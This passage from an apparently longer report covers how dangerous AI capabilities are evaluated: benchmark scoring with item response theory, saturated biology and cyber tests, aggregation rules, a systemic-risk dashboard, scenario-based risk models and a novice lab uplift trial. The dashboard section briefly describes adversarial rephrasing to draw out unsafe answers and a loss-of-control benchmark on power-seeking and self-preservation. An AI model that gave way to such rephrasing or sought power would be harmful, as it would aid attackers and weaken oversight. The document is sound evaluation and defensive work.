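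This is an improvement if the first pair consists of badly written questions that models can guess. But discrimination measures how well a question separates the models in the sample, which need not have anything to do with danger. For example, a question about the one laboratory step that defeats most novices may have low discrimination if that step requires a skill unrelated to the rest of the test. IRT will then give the question little weight, and if assessors drop it to save money, the test will no longer cover the step they most needed to assess.

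WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that most questions in its biology part separate models weakly, while a few separate them strongly. A short version of such a test can therefore closely reproduce the full result. In a Stanford University paper on six benchmarks, Ramprasath recovered nearly the same ranking of models (a rank correlation above 0.95) from as few as 5% of the questions.

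Estimating the properties of questions requires data from many models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding models improves the estimates for questions, whereas adding questions mainly improves the estimates for models. It also reports that a widely used program can become unstable when nearly all models give the same answer. Both results are a concern for private weapons tests, because perhaps only a developer's own models have taken them, and those models may all fail the hard questions.

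IRT also assumes that, once ability is accounted for, errors are random and unrelated. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems systematically violate this assumption, because their answers shift with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding conversation. But a book on AI measurement from the Stanford AIMS Lab reports that the standard IRT models fit AI benchmark data well. Both can be right, because a formula may accurately predict which questions a model will miss under one prompt even if a different prompt shifts the whole set of answers. The quality of an ability estimate therefore depends on the quality of the elicitation. If a model refuses half the questions, IRT will treat the refusals as a lack of ability unless the assessors handle them separately.

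Some tasks may not fit item response theory (IRT) at all. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) used a simple version of IRT to predict benchmark results from a few questions. This method worked well for law, medicine and mathematics but did substantially worse than every other method on a translation benchmark.

### How much the biology benchmarks still reveal

Benchmark saturation has caused the most difficulty for dangerous-capability assessments in the field of biology. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 ten times each on eight benchmarks. Over that period, the top score on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, rose more than fourfold, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as experts.

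Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the publicly described biology benchmarks all saturated rapidly, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skills. It adds that benchmarks nearly always leave out many complexities of real work, so it is hard to know what their saturation implies about weapons.

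*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank RAND, examines whether such tests are still useful and what their data can reveal about new AI capabilities. It combines IRT with an interpretive taxonomy, a scheme for classifying tasks by what they mean. IRT can identify the tasks that still distinguish between models, but it can't be used to explain why success on those tasks would matter, so the study uses the taxonomy for that purpose.

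Researchers found that many tasks are no longer informative, but that a "discriminating frontier" of tasks can still distinguish between models. Models have recently improved mainly on difficult tasks that, in theory, bear on real-world risks.

A plain average can hide how much a model has improved. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, of which 80 are so easy that every recent model answers them correctly. The older model answers 2 of the other 20 correctly, and the newer model answers 12. The overall score rises from 82% to 92%, which looks like a small gain on a nearly saturated test. On the 20 questions that still distinguish between models, the score rises from 10% to 60%. An assessor who sees only the totals might conclude that the new model is about as capable as the old one and needs no further testing.

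The RAND result is also a reason not to discard a benchmark as soon as its headline score approaches 100%. However, the study links the hard tasks to real risks only in theory, through an argument about which tasks matter. It doesn't show that anyone with the newer models gets further in a laboratory, so assessors can use it to decide where to look for uplift, but not to estimate how much there is.

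Cybersecurity has a similar problem. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says the firm's AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, after extra training and with help from human experts. The article reports that Armadin had concluded by the end of 2025 that these benchmarks were "totally saturated". Armadin sells continuous security testing, so it has a commercial reason to criticize fixed tests. But *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) also classifies nearly half of 60 language model benchmarks as saturated, with higher rates among older ones.

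The same study finds that a benchmark takes longer to saturate when experts select its questions, but that keeping the questions secret makes no difference. DualChem, the chemistry test described earlier, has expert-selected questions and keeps them secret. When Scale AI tested roughly 30 models on it, they were generally about 50% accurate, as FedScoop reports, and even the best were well short of the ceiling. Scale's policy head stresses the secrecy because models can learn widely distributed tests. Secrecy may therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow saturation, since a model that has memorised the answers gets a misleading score.

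### Putting several tests on one scale

To combine several tests into a single figure, an assessor first has to put the results on the same scale, a step called normalisation. The choice of scale can change which of a model's results looks strongest. On the virology tests described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8's lowest raw score is 0.470 on the image quiz, compared with 0.77 and 0.89 on the two long tasks. Dividing each score by Anthropic's cut-off for that test makes the quiz the strongest result, at 2.13, compared with 0.96 and 1.11 for the tasks.

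Another common method rescales the scores in a group of models so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100. If three models score 40, 50 and 60 on a test, the middle one gets 50 points. If a fourth model then scores 80, the middle one drops to 25 points, although nothing about it has changed. A fixed threshold can't work on such a scale, because each new highest score would make the older models look safer. Scales based on fixed reference points, such as the average human expert's score, avoid this problem.

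In a weighted average, the ratio between two weights determines how large a gain in one score offsets a loss in the other. If virology knowledge has a weight of 0.4 and laboratory diagnosis a weight of 0.2, a one-point gain in knowledge makes up for a two-point loss in diagnosis. People often choose weights to express how important each ability is, but in the formula the weights determine how much of one ability can replace another, even if an attack requires an ability that has no substitute.

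Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose an assessor averages two tests, and every model scores between 88 and 92 on the first and between 20 and 70 on the second. The second test determines almost the entire ranking. The assessor could rescale both tests to have the same spread, but then a four-point difference on the first test would count as much as a 50-point difference on the second. If the small differences on the first test are mostly luck, rescaling would give that luck about as much influence on the combined score as the second test has.

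Double counting is a less visible form of weighting, as in the earlier example where four of five tests were on virology. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total, and finds three underlying abilities, which three 25-question tests can estimate. Averaging the eight benchmark scores could therefore give one ability far more weight than another if more benchmarks cover it. A simple remedy is to average within each ability first and then across abilities.

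Tests of unrelated skills can correlate strongly because newer and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so assessors can't identify double counting from correlation alone. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares the totals of 56 benchmarks and, for 37 of them, the individual answers. For three pairs, the totals moved together, but separate traits explained the individual answers better than the totals would suggest. One pair was a multiple-choice safety test and questions from a law school admission exam. Merging two such tests would be a mistake, because a developer might later train a model that improves on only one of them. Correlated tests also affect how much confidence a verdict deserves, since four results that share a flaw are weaker evidence than four independent ones.

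Assessors must also check whether a high or a low score signals danger. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, gives a model a higher WMDP score when it refuses or fails to give the dangerous knowledge. It found that models with stronger general reasoning tended to score lower, and that WMDP scores were more strongly associated with reasoning than with safety. If assessors averaged this version of the test with an ordinary biology quiz, an increase in hazardous knowledge could raise the quiz score and lower the WMDP score, so the average might barely change.

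### Which rule fits which attack

Suppose two models take the same four tests of dangerous abilities, and the assessors convert the results to a scale from 0 to 100. Model A scores 90, 90, 90 and 10. Model B scores 65 on all four.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 65 | A |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 65 | B |
| Minimum | 10 | 65 | B |
| Maximum | 90 | 65 | A |

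The arithmetic mean allows full compensation, because a ten-point gain on any test cancels a ten-point loss on another. A's three high scores therefore make up for its one failure. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which makes compensation harder as a score approaches zero. If A's weakest score rises from 10 to 20, its geometric mean rises from 52 to 62. Raising one of its other scores from 90 to 100 adds only about one point. The minimum allows no compensation, because it uses only the lowest score.

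This choice arises for any composite indicator, a single figure that combines measurements of different things. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines health, education and income. In 2010, the UN replaced the index's arithmetic mean with a geometric mean, so that a country could no longer fully offset poor health with high income.

These rules lie on a continuum described by the generalised mean, a formula that raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. It gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p nears 0, the minimum as p becomes very negative, and the maximum as p becomes very large. Model A ranks above model B only when p is above about 0.65, and the scores provide no basis for choosing 0.7 over 0.6.

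The justification has to come from the scenario, as in the earlier example of virology knowledge and laboratory work. Suppose the four tests match four steps that an attacker must complete. If each score were the chance of success at that step, and those chances were independent, the chance of completing all four would be their product. For A that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%, and for B it is 0.65 to the fourth power, or about 18%. Test scores are rarely such probabilities, but assessors can at least use the minimum to identify the step most likely to stop the attacker. The next section covers how to estimate the probability of a whole scenario.

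If the tests instead correspond to four alternative routes, the maximum score is the better measure, and model A is clearly more dangerous because it scored 90.

Jo and Wilson describe the same distinction in models of how people answer exam questions. In an "AND gate", a person needs every relevant skill to solve a problem. In an "OR gate", any one of the skills is enough, because the problem can be solved in several ways. These models also include the probability of a "slip", where someone with the right skills still fails, and of a "guess", where someone without them succeeds by luck or a shortcut. Similarly, in an attack, a capable model can slip by giving one bad instruction, and the equivalent of a guess is that an attacker can get past A's weak step by hiring someone who knows how to do it.

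Many real attacks combine the two structures. Irregular treats each threat as something an AI system could carry out through several combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum requirements. The system poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of at least one combination, so scoring takes the minimum within each combination and then the maximum across combinations. In Irregular's example, an autonomous AI agent that can only write deceptive emails poses no risk of attacking a large corporate network, but one that also has basic knowledge of exploiting software and moving between computers might.

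The way tests are grouped can change a model's overall score even when its test scores stay the same. Suppose one route requires the abilities in the first and second tests, and another requires those in the third and fourth. Model A scores 90 on the first route and 10 on the second, so its overall score is 90, the score for its better route, against 65 for model B. But if both routes also require the ability in the fourth test, A's overall score falls to 10. Every aggregation rule is based on a scenario like one of these. Even a plain average is valid only if a surplus of one ability can always make up for a shortage of another, which is rarely true in weapons development.

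Assessors can also keep the scores separate. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. They report separate scores for how much hazardous knowledge a model has, how well it resists repeated attempts to make it misbehave, how often it withholds harmful content, and how useful that content is to an attacker when the model provides it. They consider adding these scores meaningless because the units differ, and they argue that normalising the scores afterwards cannot make unrelated benchmarks comparable. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, which a combined score would have hidden.

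Whoever decides about safeguards still needs a rule for turning a profile's several entries into one decision, but the profile lets them choose that rule openly, with the scenario in mind. Jin and colleagues also identify a problem that affects even a single entry. Their automated judge ranked responses in roughly the same order as three human experts, but on a 100-point scale its scores averaged 23.8 points higher than the experts' for resistance and 18.4 points higher for the usefulness of harmful content. They therefore use it only to rank models. Comparing a model with a fixed threshold requires the scores themselves to be accurate.

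### The Systemic Risk Index

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dashboard released in September 2026. Its Systemic Risk Index combines results from 19 public benchmarks with 1,188 test items and covers 18 models. The benchmarks are grouped into the four categories of systemic risk in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The scores measure how safely a model behaves, with 100 the safest.

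Each item goes through three stages. The model first receives the item as published, but this result doesn't count because the model may have memorised the item in training. The model then faces four variations that change the wording, tone or framing, or prompt it to reconsider its answer. Finally, it gets the same request inside a simulated workplace with documents, a conversation history and pressure to complete the task. Fixed rules or two AI judges grade the responses. The judges agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

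The index's weights are not stated explicitly, but the published provider scores match a plain average of the four categories, and each category score matches a plain average of its graded benchmarks. Loss of control has only one benchmark, a set of forced-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation, so that benchmark determines 25% of the overall score. Manipulation has 11 benchmarks, each worth about 2%. The loss-of-control questions therefore count 11 times as much as the test of whether a model will agree to manipulate people for an unethical goal.

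The manipulation category also contains some double counting. Three of its 11 benchmarks use the same kind of human-rights scenarios. One draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and another on the European Convention, and their scores correlate at about 0.96 across the nine providers shown, so merging these two would make sense. The third measures how much a model's answers change when it is told to defend the state instead of the individual. Its results follow a quite different pattern, so it adds new information.

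Leaving out a benchmark can matter more than any of these weights. The index shows WMDP, scored so that hazardous knowledge lowers the result, as a diagnostic but doesn't count it toward the grade. Anthropic's models score 94.4 and 77.0 on the two graded weapons benchmarks, for an average of 85.7 and a grade of A−. Their WMDP score is 8.1, which indicates extensive hazardous knowledge, and including it would reduce the average to 59.8, about a C+. Excluding it is reasonable because the other two tests measure whether a model agrees to help, while WMDP measures what it knows. But this means the A− is not evidence that these models lack dangerous knowledge.

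Users can bring capability back in with a slider. It combines the safety score, *s*, with a general capability score, *c*, from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The weight *w* runs from 0, where only safe behaviour counts, to 1, where only low capability counts. At w = 0, a well-behaved, capable model with s = 85 and c = 55 scores 85, and a less well-behaved, weaker model with s = 72 and c = 20 scores 72. At w = 0.5, the first scores √(85 × 45), or about 62, and the second scores √(72 × 80), or about 76. The second model overtakes the first once *w* passes about 0.22. Because the formula is a weighted geometric mean, the combined score falls more and more steeply as *c* approaches 100. However, *c* measures general capability, so a model with a modest *c* could still be unusually good at virology.

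Another switch replaces the average score with a worst-case score, which is the mean of each item's lowest scores from the last two stages. All 18 models scored between 14 and 37 points lower on this measure. Claude Sonnet 5 fell least, from 87.85 to 73.09, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell most, from 72.42 to 35.83. Gemma 4 31B had almost the same average score as this Llama model, at 72.35, but its worst-case score of 50.28 was more than 14 points higher.

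Part of any such fall is due to chance. A model with an independent 90% chance of behaving safely on each of five attempts would behave safely on all five only 59% of the time. The lower figure is more relevant to an attacker who can rephrase a request until something works, while the average better describes the risk from people who ask once. Some rewrites also changed the harm they were meant to preserve. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample kept the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did, so a low score on manipulation may sometimes result from a changed question.

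In the index, the worst case is the lowest score, because low scores mean unsafe behaviour. On a test of dangerous capabilities, it is the highest score. If a model scores 10, 30 and 80 on three attempts at a cyberattack, a cautious assessor would use the 80, since the minimum would make the model look least dangerous. The minimum was justified in the earlier example of models A and B because the attacker needed every step, so the weakest one limited the danger.

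Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and rate their own understanding on a five-point scale. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 for understanding what the score represents, but only 10 did for understanding what it does not represent. Only 12 gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that the dashboard makes clear that one combined score is not enough to call an organisation safe. The participants were a convenience sample. The study also did not test their understanding, so some of the 20 who were confident about the meaning of the score may have been wrong.

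## Using scenarios to judge what a capability would change

To estimate how many more attacks would succeed because an AI model is available, assessors choose a threat model and list the steps an attacker has to complete. They then estimate the chance of success at each step with and without the AI model and compare the results. A combined score can rank AI models, but it can't provide this estimate.

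### A worked example with four steps

Suppose an attack has four steps and fails if any one of them fails. Experts estimate that an attacker without the model has a 0.5 chance of succeeding at the first step, 0.2 at the second, 0.4 at the third and 0.5 at the fourth. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the probability that the whole attack succeeds is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%.

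Now suppose a model adds 0.4 to the chance of success at just one step.

| Step that improves | Chance at that step | Chance of the whole attack | Compared with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 → 0.9 | 3.6% | 1.8 times |
| Second | 0.2 → 0.6 | 6% | 3 times |
| Third | 0.4 → 0.8 | 4% | 2 times |
| Fourth | 0.5 → 0.9 | 3.6% | 1.8 times |

An assessor who tested the steps separately would record the same gain in every row, yet the risk triples in one case and less than doubles in two others. Extra success at a step only matters if the attacker also completes the other three. The chance of that is 10% when the second step improves (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) and 4% when the first does (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5). The same gain of 0.4 therefore adds 4 percentage points to the risk at the second step and 1.6 at the first.

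The value of a gain also depends on which other steps have already improved. The gain at the third step raises the total from 2% to 4% on its own, but from 6% to 12% if the second step has already improved. Small gains can combine into a large one. A model that adds only 0.1 at every step raises the total to 5.4%, close to the 6% produced by the large gain at the second step alone. An assessor who tested only the second step, because it was the bottleneck, would see a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 and put the total at 3%.

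A model can also change how many people attempt an attack. If 20 attackers each make one attempt a year, raising their chance of success from 2% to 6% raises the average number of successful attacks from 0.4 to 1.2 a year. If the model also attracts another 20 attackers, the average rises to 2.4, six times the original figure. Tests of the four steps would account only for the threefold increase that comes from the higher chance of success.

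A poor list of steps makes the result unreliable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends including only steps that are essential to the attack, and avoiding steps that fail for the same reason as an earlier one, since that would count one obstacle twice. It also describes how narrower steps are easier to match with tests but commit the assessors to a particular route. An expert who estimates the chance of "getting in" can allow for methods that nobody has written down, which isn't possible when the question is about one method.

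### When the steps are not independent

The 2% in the example depends heavily on the steps being independent of each other. With the same four chances, the total could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. It would be 20% if everyone who managed the second step, the hardest, was skilled enough to manage the others too, and 0% if everyone who managed the second step failed the first.

Differences in skill are the most obvious reason the steps are not independent. A capable attacker does better at every step, so more attackers complete all the steps than multiplying the average success rates would suggest. The model can also link the steps. An error about the target in its advice at the first step may carry into its later advice, while a correct account of the target helps at every step. Detection links the steps too, since an attacker whom the police notice at the first step may never reach the second.

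Assessors can avoid the assumption by estimating, for each step, what share of the attackers who completed the earlier steps would complete this one. Multiplying these conditional probabilities is always valid, but they are harder to estimate because few people have reached the later steps and most tests don't start from them. A benchmark usually gives the model a fresh, tidy task, while a real attacker at the third step has to work with whatever the second step produced.

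### SaferAI's method

Murray and colleagues developed their method at SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, and tried it first on cyberattacks. They define a scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. Their example categories allow 560 combinations, so they favour those that are realistic, have historical precedents and seem likely to be affected by AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports results for nine scenarios, which range from email fraud by an amateur who diverts company payments, to the theft of defence secrets by a state agency.

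Each scenario produces one number, the expected damage in dollars per year:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers arrange these quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Benchmark results sit at the top, with arrows running to the chance of success at each step of the attack and to the other factors in the formula. If someone enters a higher benchmark score, the network recalculates every quantity below it.

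The network also records how the parts of a step combine. Suppose a step has two parts, each with an independent 0.3 chance of success. If the attacker needs both, the chance of completing the step is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, the chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. If either is enough but trying one rules out the other, the chance is 0.3.

#### The baseline and the benchmarks

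The first set of estimates describes attacks without useful AI. The researchers take these figures from incident records, government agencies and security companies, and an outside expert reviews each scenario. To test the review, they altered three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario and invented reasons for the changes, and the expert objected to all three. This small test shows that the expert wasn't simply approving what he saw. The researchers still worry that experts who are shown finished estimates may shift their own judgements towards them, and that the underlying data are poor because attackers rarely publish their failures.

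The researchers use two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or repair. The researchers rank the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took, rather than using item response theory to estimate difficulty from many models' answers. BountyBench has no such times, so an AI model ranks its tasks and a human expert checks part of the ranking. The researchers pick five tasks from each list, ranging from easy to hard.

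For each task, the experts consider a hypothetical AI model that can reliably (more than nine times in ten) do that task and everything easier, but nothing harder. They estimate the chance that attackers with full access to this model would complete a given step of the attack. The cyber paper places real models on this scale by the hardest task they complete in a single attempt. This standard is looser, because a model that succeeds at a task only half the time has an even chance of meeting it.

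#### Asking the experts

The experts follow the IDEA protocol, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each expert first works alone and gives four figures for every question: the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. They then meet to discuss their reasons, and each makes a second estimate in private. The researchers combine only the second estimates. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

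This process takes weeks or months for one scenario. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Their scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert answered 50 questions in each round.

For the other eight, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, so most of the published results come from simulated experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

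#### Simulating the spread

In the last stage, the researchers turn the ranges into a total by fitting a curve to each expert's answers and running a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor, multiplies the values and records the result. Thousands of draws would show both the average damage and how widely the plausible totals vary.

In each draw, the computer takes all its values from the same expert, because mixing values from different experts can produce an estimate that none of them holds. Suppose one expert thinks there are 10 attackers, each with a 10% chance of success, and another thinks there are 100, each with a 1% chance. Both expect one successful attack. Combining one expert's number of attackers with the other's chance of success would give either 10 expected successes or 0.1.

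### What the cyber models found

The researchers ran the simulations in October 2025, when the best results were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. At that level, AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most in the one with the amateur email fraudster. A model able to do all the benchmark tasks would raise the damage much further.

None of the four factors in the formula consistently drove the increase. The researchers measure each factor's share on a logarithmic scale, so that the shares add up to the total increase. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the chance of success, damage would double three times, an eightfold rise. The number of attackers would account for one of the three doublings, or one-third of the increase, and the chance of success for two-thirds. Attempts per attacker did not have the largest share in any scenario,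 partly because the simulated experts expected attackers to face limits such as infrastructure and the risk of arrest.

The researchers also paired some scenarios to see whether AI would help attackers move to bigger targets. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, where the increase was mostly in attacks on smaller companies. For infrastructure, the number of attackers going after large targets grew faster, but the number of successful attacks on those targets grew more slowly.

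In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell. Murray and colleagues explain that the simulated experts thought current AI tools would mislead capable attackers or slow them down, and that the experts' ranges were narrower than the baseline ranges. The second explanation has nothing to do with AI. For quantities such as damage, the method calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. With a best guess of 10, the average is 30 if the range is 0 to 140, but 10 if the range is 5 to 15. Expected damage can therefore fall by two-thirds even if no one expects a typical attack to do less damage.

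In the ransomware scenario, which used both human and simulated experts, the choice of expert made a large difference to the estimated risk. For the chance of success at each step, the simulated experts were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so estimates that were 70% too low on each of three quantities would make the total about 37 times too low. In practice, the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate. This suggests that the other eight results may be too low, although agreement with nine human experts wouldn't prove that an estimate was right.

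The human answers also have problems. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of AI capability. An expert who thought the benchmark tasks were irrelevant to the question would answer this way, and in some cases there is good reason to think they are. For example, the method uses the two benchmarks for steps that depend on deceiving people, an ability neither benchmark tests. The researchers acknowledge this and assume that skill at the benchmark tasks gives some indication of skill at other tasks.

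The experts also varied in how well their stated uncertainty matched their disagreement with the group. The correlation between the two averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were far from the consensus but no less sure of their estimates. The human estimates were also so skewed that more than three-quarters of the simulations gave a smaller increase in risk than the headline average.

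The risk models assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's abilities and that defences don't improve, which both tend to make the risk look higher. Experts estimated average damage, which may understate rare disasters. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest using them to compare risks.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) takes a broader approach, adapting a method that became prominent during the Apollo space programme and is now common in nuclear power. Engineers divide a nuclear plant into parts, find out how often each part fails, and calculate how often a combination of failures would damage the reactor core. This method is hard to apply directly to AI because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an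 AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered.

Under the framework, assessors therefore begin by surveying the system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, and asking which hazards each could create. They then trace paths from the hazards to harm in society, and also work backwards from possible harms. For each path, they estimate how likely and severe the harm is and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

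SaferAI's methodology paper summarises the framework's suggested formula for likelihood:

chance of harm = chance the capability exists × chance of misuse if it exists × chance of harm if misused

All four steps of the earlier example would fall within the last term. The framework also uses bands rather than exact values, each typically covering a factor of ten or more, because there is so little data on unprecedented events. If one band ran from 1% to 10%, a model that raised an attack's chance of success from 2% to 6% would triple the risk, but the report card would show no change.

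SaferAI's method can detect that difference, but only in the few scenarios its researchers have time to model. Murray and colleagues say the broader survey could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. A developer could use the survey to find neglected dangers and rule out trivial ones, then model the most serious paths step by step. Both methods still require judgement about rare events. Wisakanto and colleagues defend bands as a more honest way to express that judgement, although a band can still be wrong.

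### Acting out the steps

Assessors can replace some of these estimates with observations by having a model, or people using one, attempt the steps.

#### The 32-step network range

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models on a network range, a practice computer network that the models can attack without harming anyone. The attack has 32 steps, so a model has to build on its earlier work as it goes, which a benchmark of separate puzzles doesn't require.

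Suppose the 32 steps come in a fixed order, a run ends at the first failure, and a model has the same chance of success at each step. With a 90% chance, it completes about nine steps on average and finishes only 3% of runs. With a 98% chance, it completes about 23 steps on average and finishes 52% of runs, so a modest gain in reliability at each step greatly increases the share of complete runs. A model that always gets stuck at step 31 would average 30 steps but never finish. An assessor therefore needs to see the average number of steps, the share of complete runs and where the failures occur.

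A complete run shows that a model can link the necessary skills on that network. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed against a real organisation, whose staff may notice the intruder or disconnect machines, and whose network may be set up differently. A range also can't show who would use the model, how many targets they would choose or how much damage would follow. In SaferAI's formula, a range provides evidence about the chance of success but not about the other three factors. Failure is more informative if the assessors gave the model plenty of time and good tools, but a model that can't finish alone might still help a person who takes over where it gets stuck.

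#### The novice laboratory trial

The 153-participant laboratory trial mentioned earlier tested people rather than a model working alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and to leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

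Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They received goals, a fully equipped laboratory and a stock list that included irrelevant materials, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that this difference doesn't show that AI made them worse, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

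The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate group of experts and forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its finding of no significant difference therefore falls well short of showing that AI gave no meaningful help.

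The more detailed results lean towards a small benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive and growing, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the main tasks into 22 smaller steps, more of the AI group than the internet group reached 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

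A factor of 1.4 for one task would matter more over a whole attack. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent steps, and no step was close to certain, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7. The same calculation gives 0.4 at the low end of the range and 18 at the high end. The trial's result for completing all three central tasks is evidence against even a 2.7-fold increase, because the top of its confidence interval is 2.62.

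The trial also suggests why benchmark scores can be a poor guide to uplift. Models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, and a novice may not recognise a mistake that an expert would catch. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, but the participants who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at the cell task.

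The trial's conditions differed from those of a real attack. The organisers made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks, and not asking anyone to link the tasks into one continuous project. But participants also had to stop after eight weeks and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, which made success harder. Because they chose which tasks to attempt, and had to pass the cell task before trying to produce the virus, the results for individual tasks can't be used directly as step probabilities in a model like SaferAI's. Hong and colleagues add that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. Later models may make fewer of the errors that held these participants back.

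### Missing paths and false precision

Critics can object that scenario models give precise answers only because they leave out whatever nobody imagined. SaferAI's researchers recognise that their method is open to this objection. Models of this kind often include a "leak" term for all the routes to success that aren't on the diagram, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. If the attack in the worked example had an unlisted route with a 3% chance of success, the true total would be about 5%, not 2%. An AI model that made this route easier would raise the risk without changing any of the four estimates.

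Assessors can make this worse by selecting attacks with a historical record, which favours things people already do without AI. Murray and colleagues think this selection is acceptable over the next 12 months, because entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk in that time. The argument gets weaker over longer periods. An attack that never happens today also has a baseline of zero, so experts can't estimate the number of attackers by multiplying the baseline and have to guess it from scratch.

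Even when the list of steps is complete, small errors in the estimates compound. If each of the four chances in the example could be 0.1 too high or too low, the overall chance without the model could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.4%. The upper end is close to the 6% that experts expect with the model. A report that gave only the 2% estimate would leave out this uncertainty.

An assessor can be more confident in how much a model multiplies a risk than in how large the risk is, provided that the estimate for the affected step is sound. If the model affects only the second step, the probabilities of the other three cancel out when the two totals are compared, and the risk triples whether the total began at 0.5% or 5%. This comparison is useful for ranking models or deciding which step to defend, but less useful for applying a threshold that limits total risk.

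Murray and colleagues' main reply is that explicit numbers show experts exactly where they disagree. Two people who both think a model would "significantly" help attackers may mean quite different things. If one puts the second step at 0.3 and the other at 0.6, they can discuss that step, look for evidence and perhaps design a test for it. Events can also show that the numbers are wrong. If a scenario predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, whoever built it has to revisit the estimates. SaferAI's ransomware model, for example, predicts that once AI can do all the BountyBench tasks, attacks per group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice.

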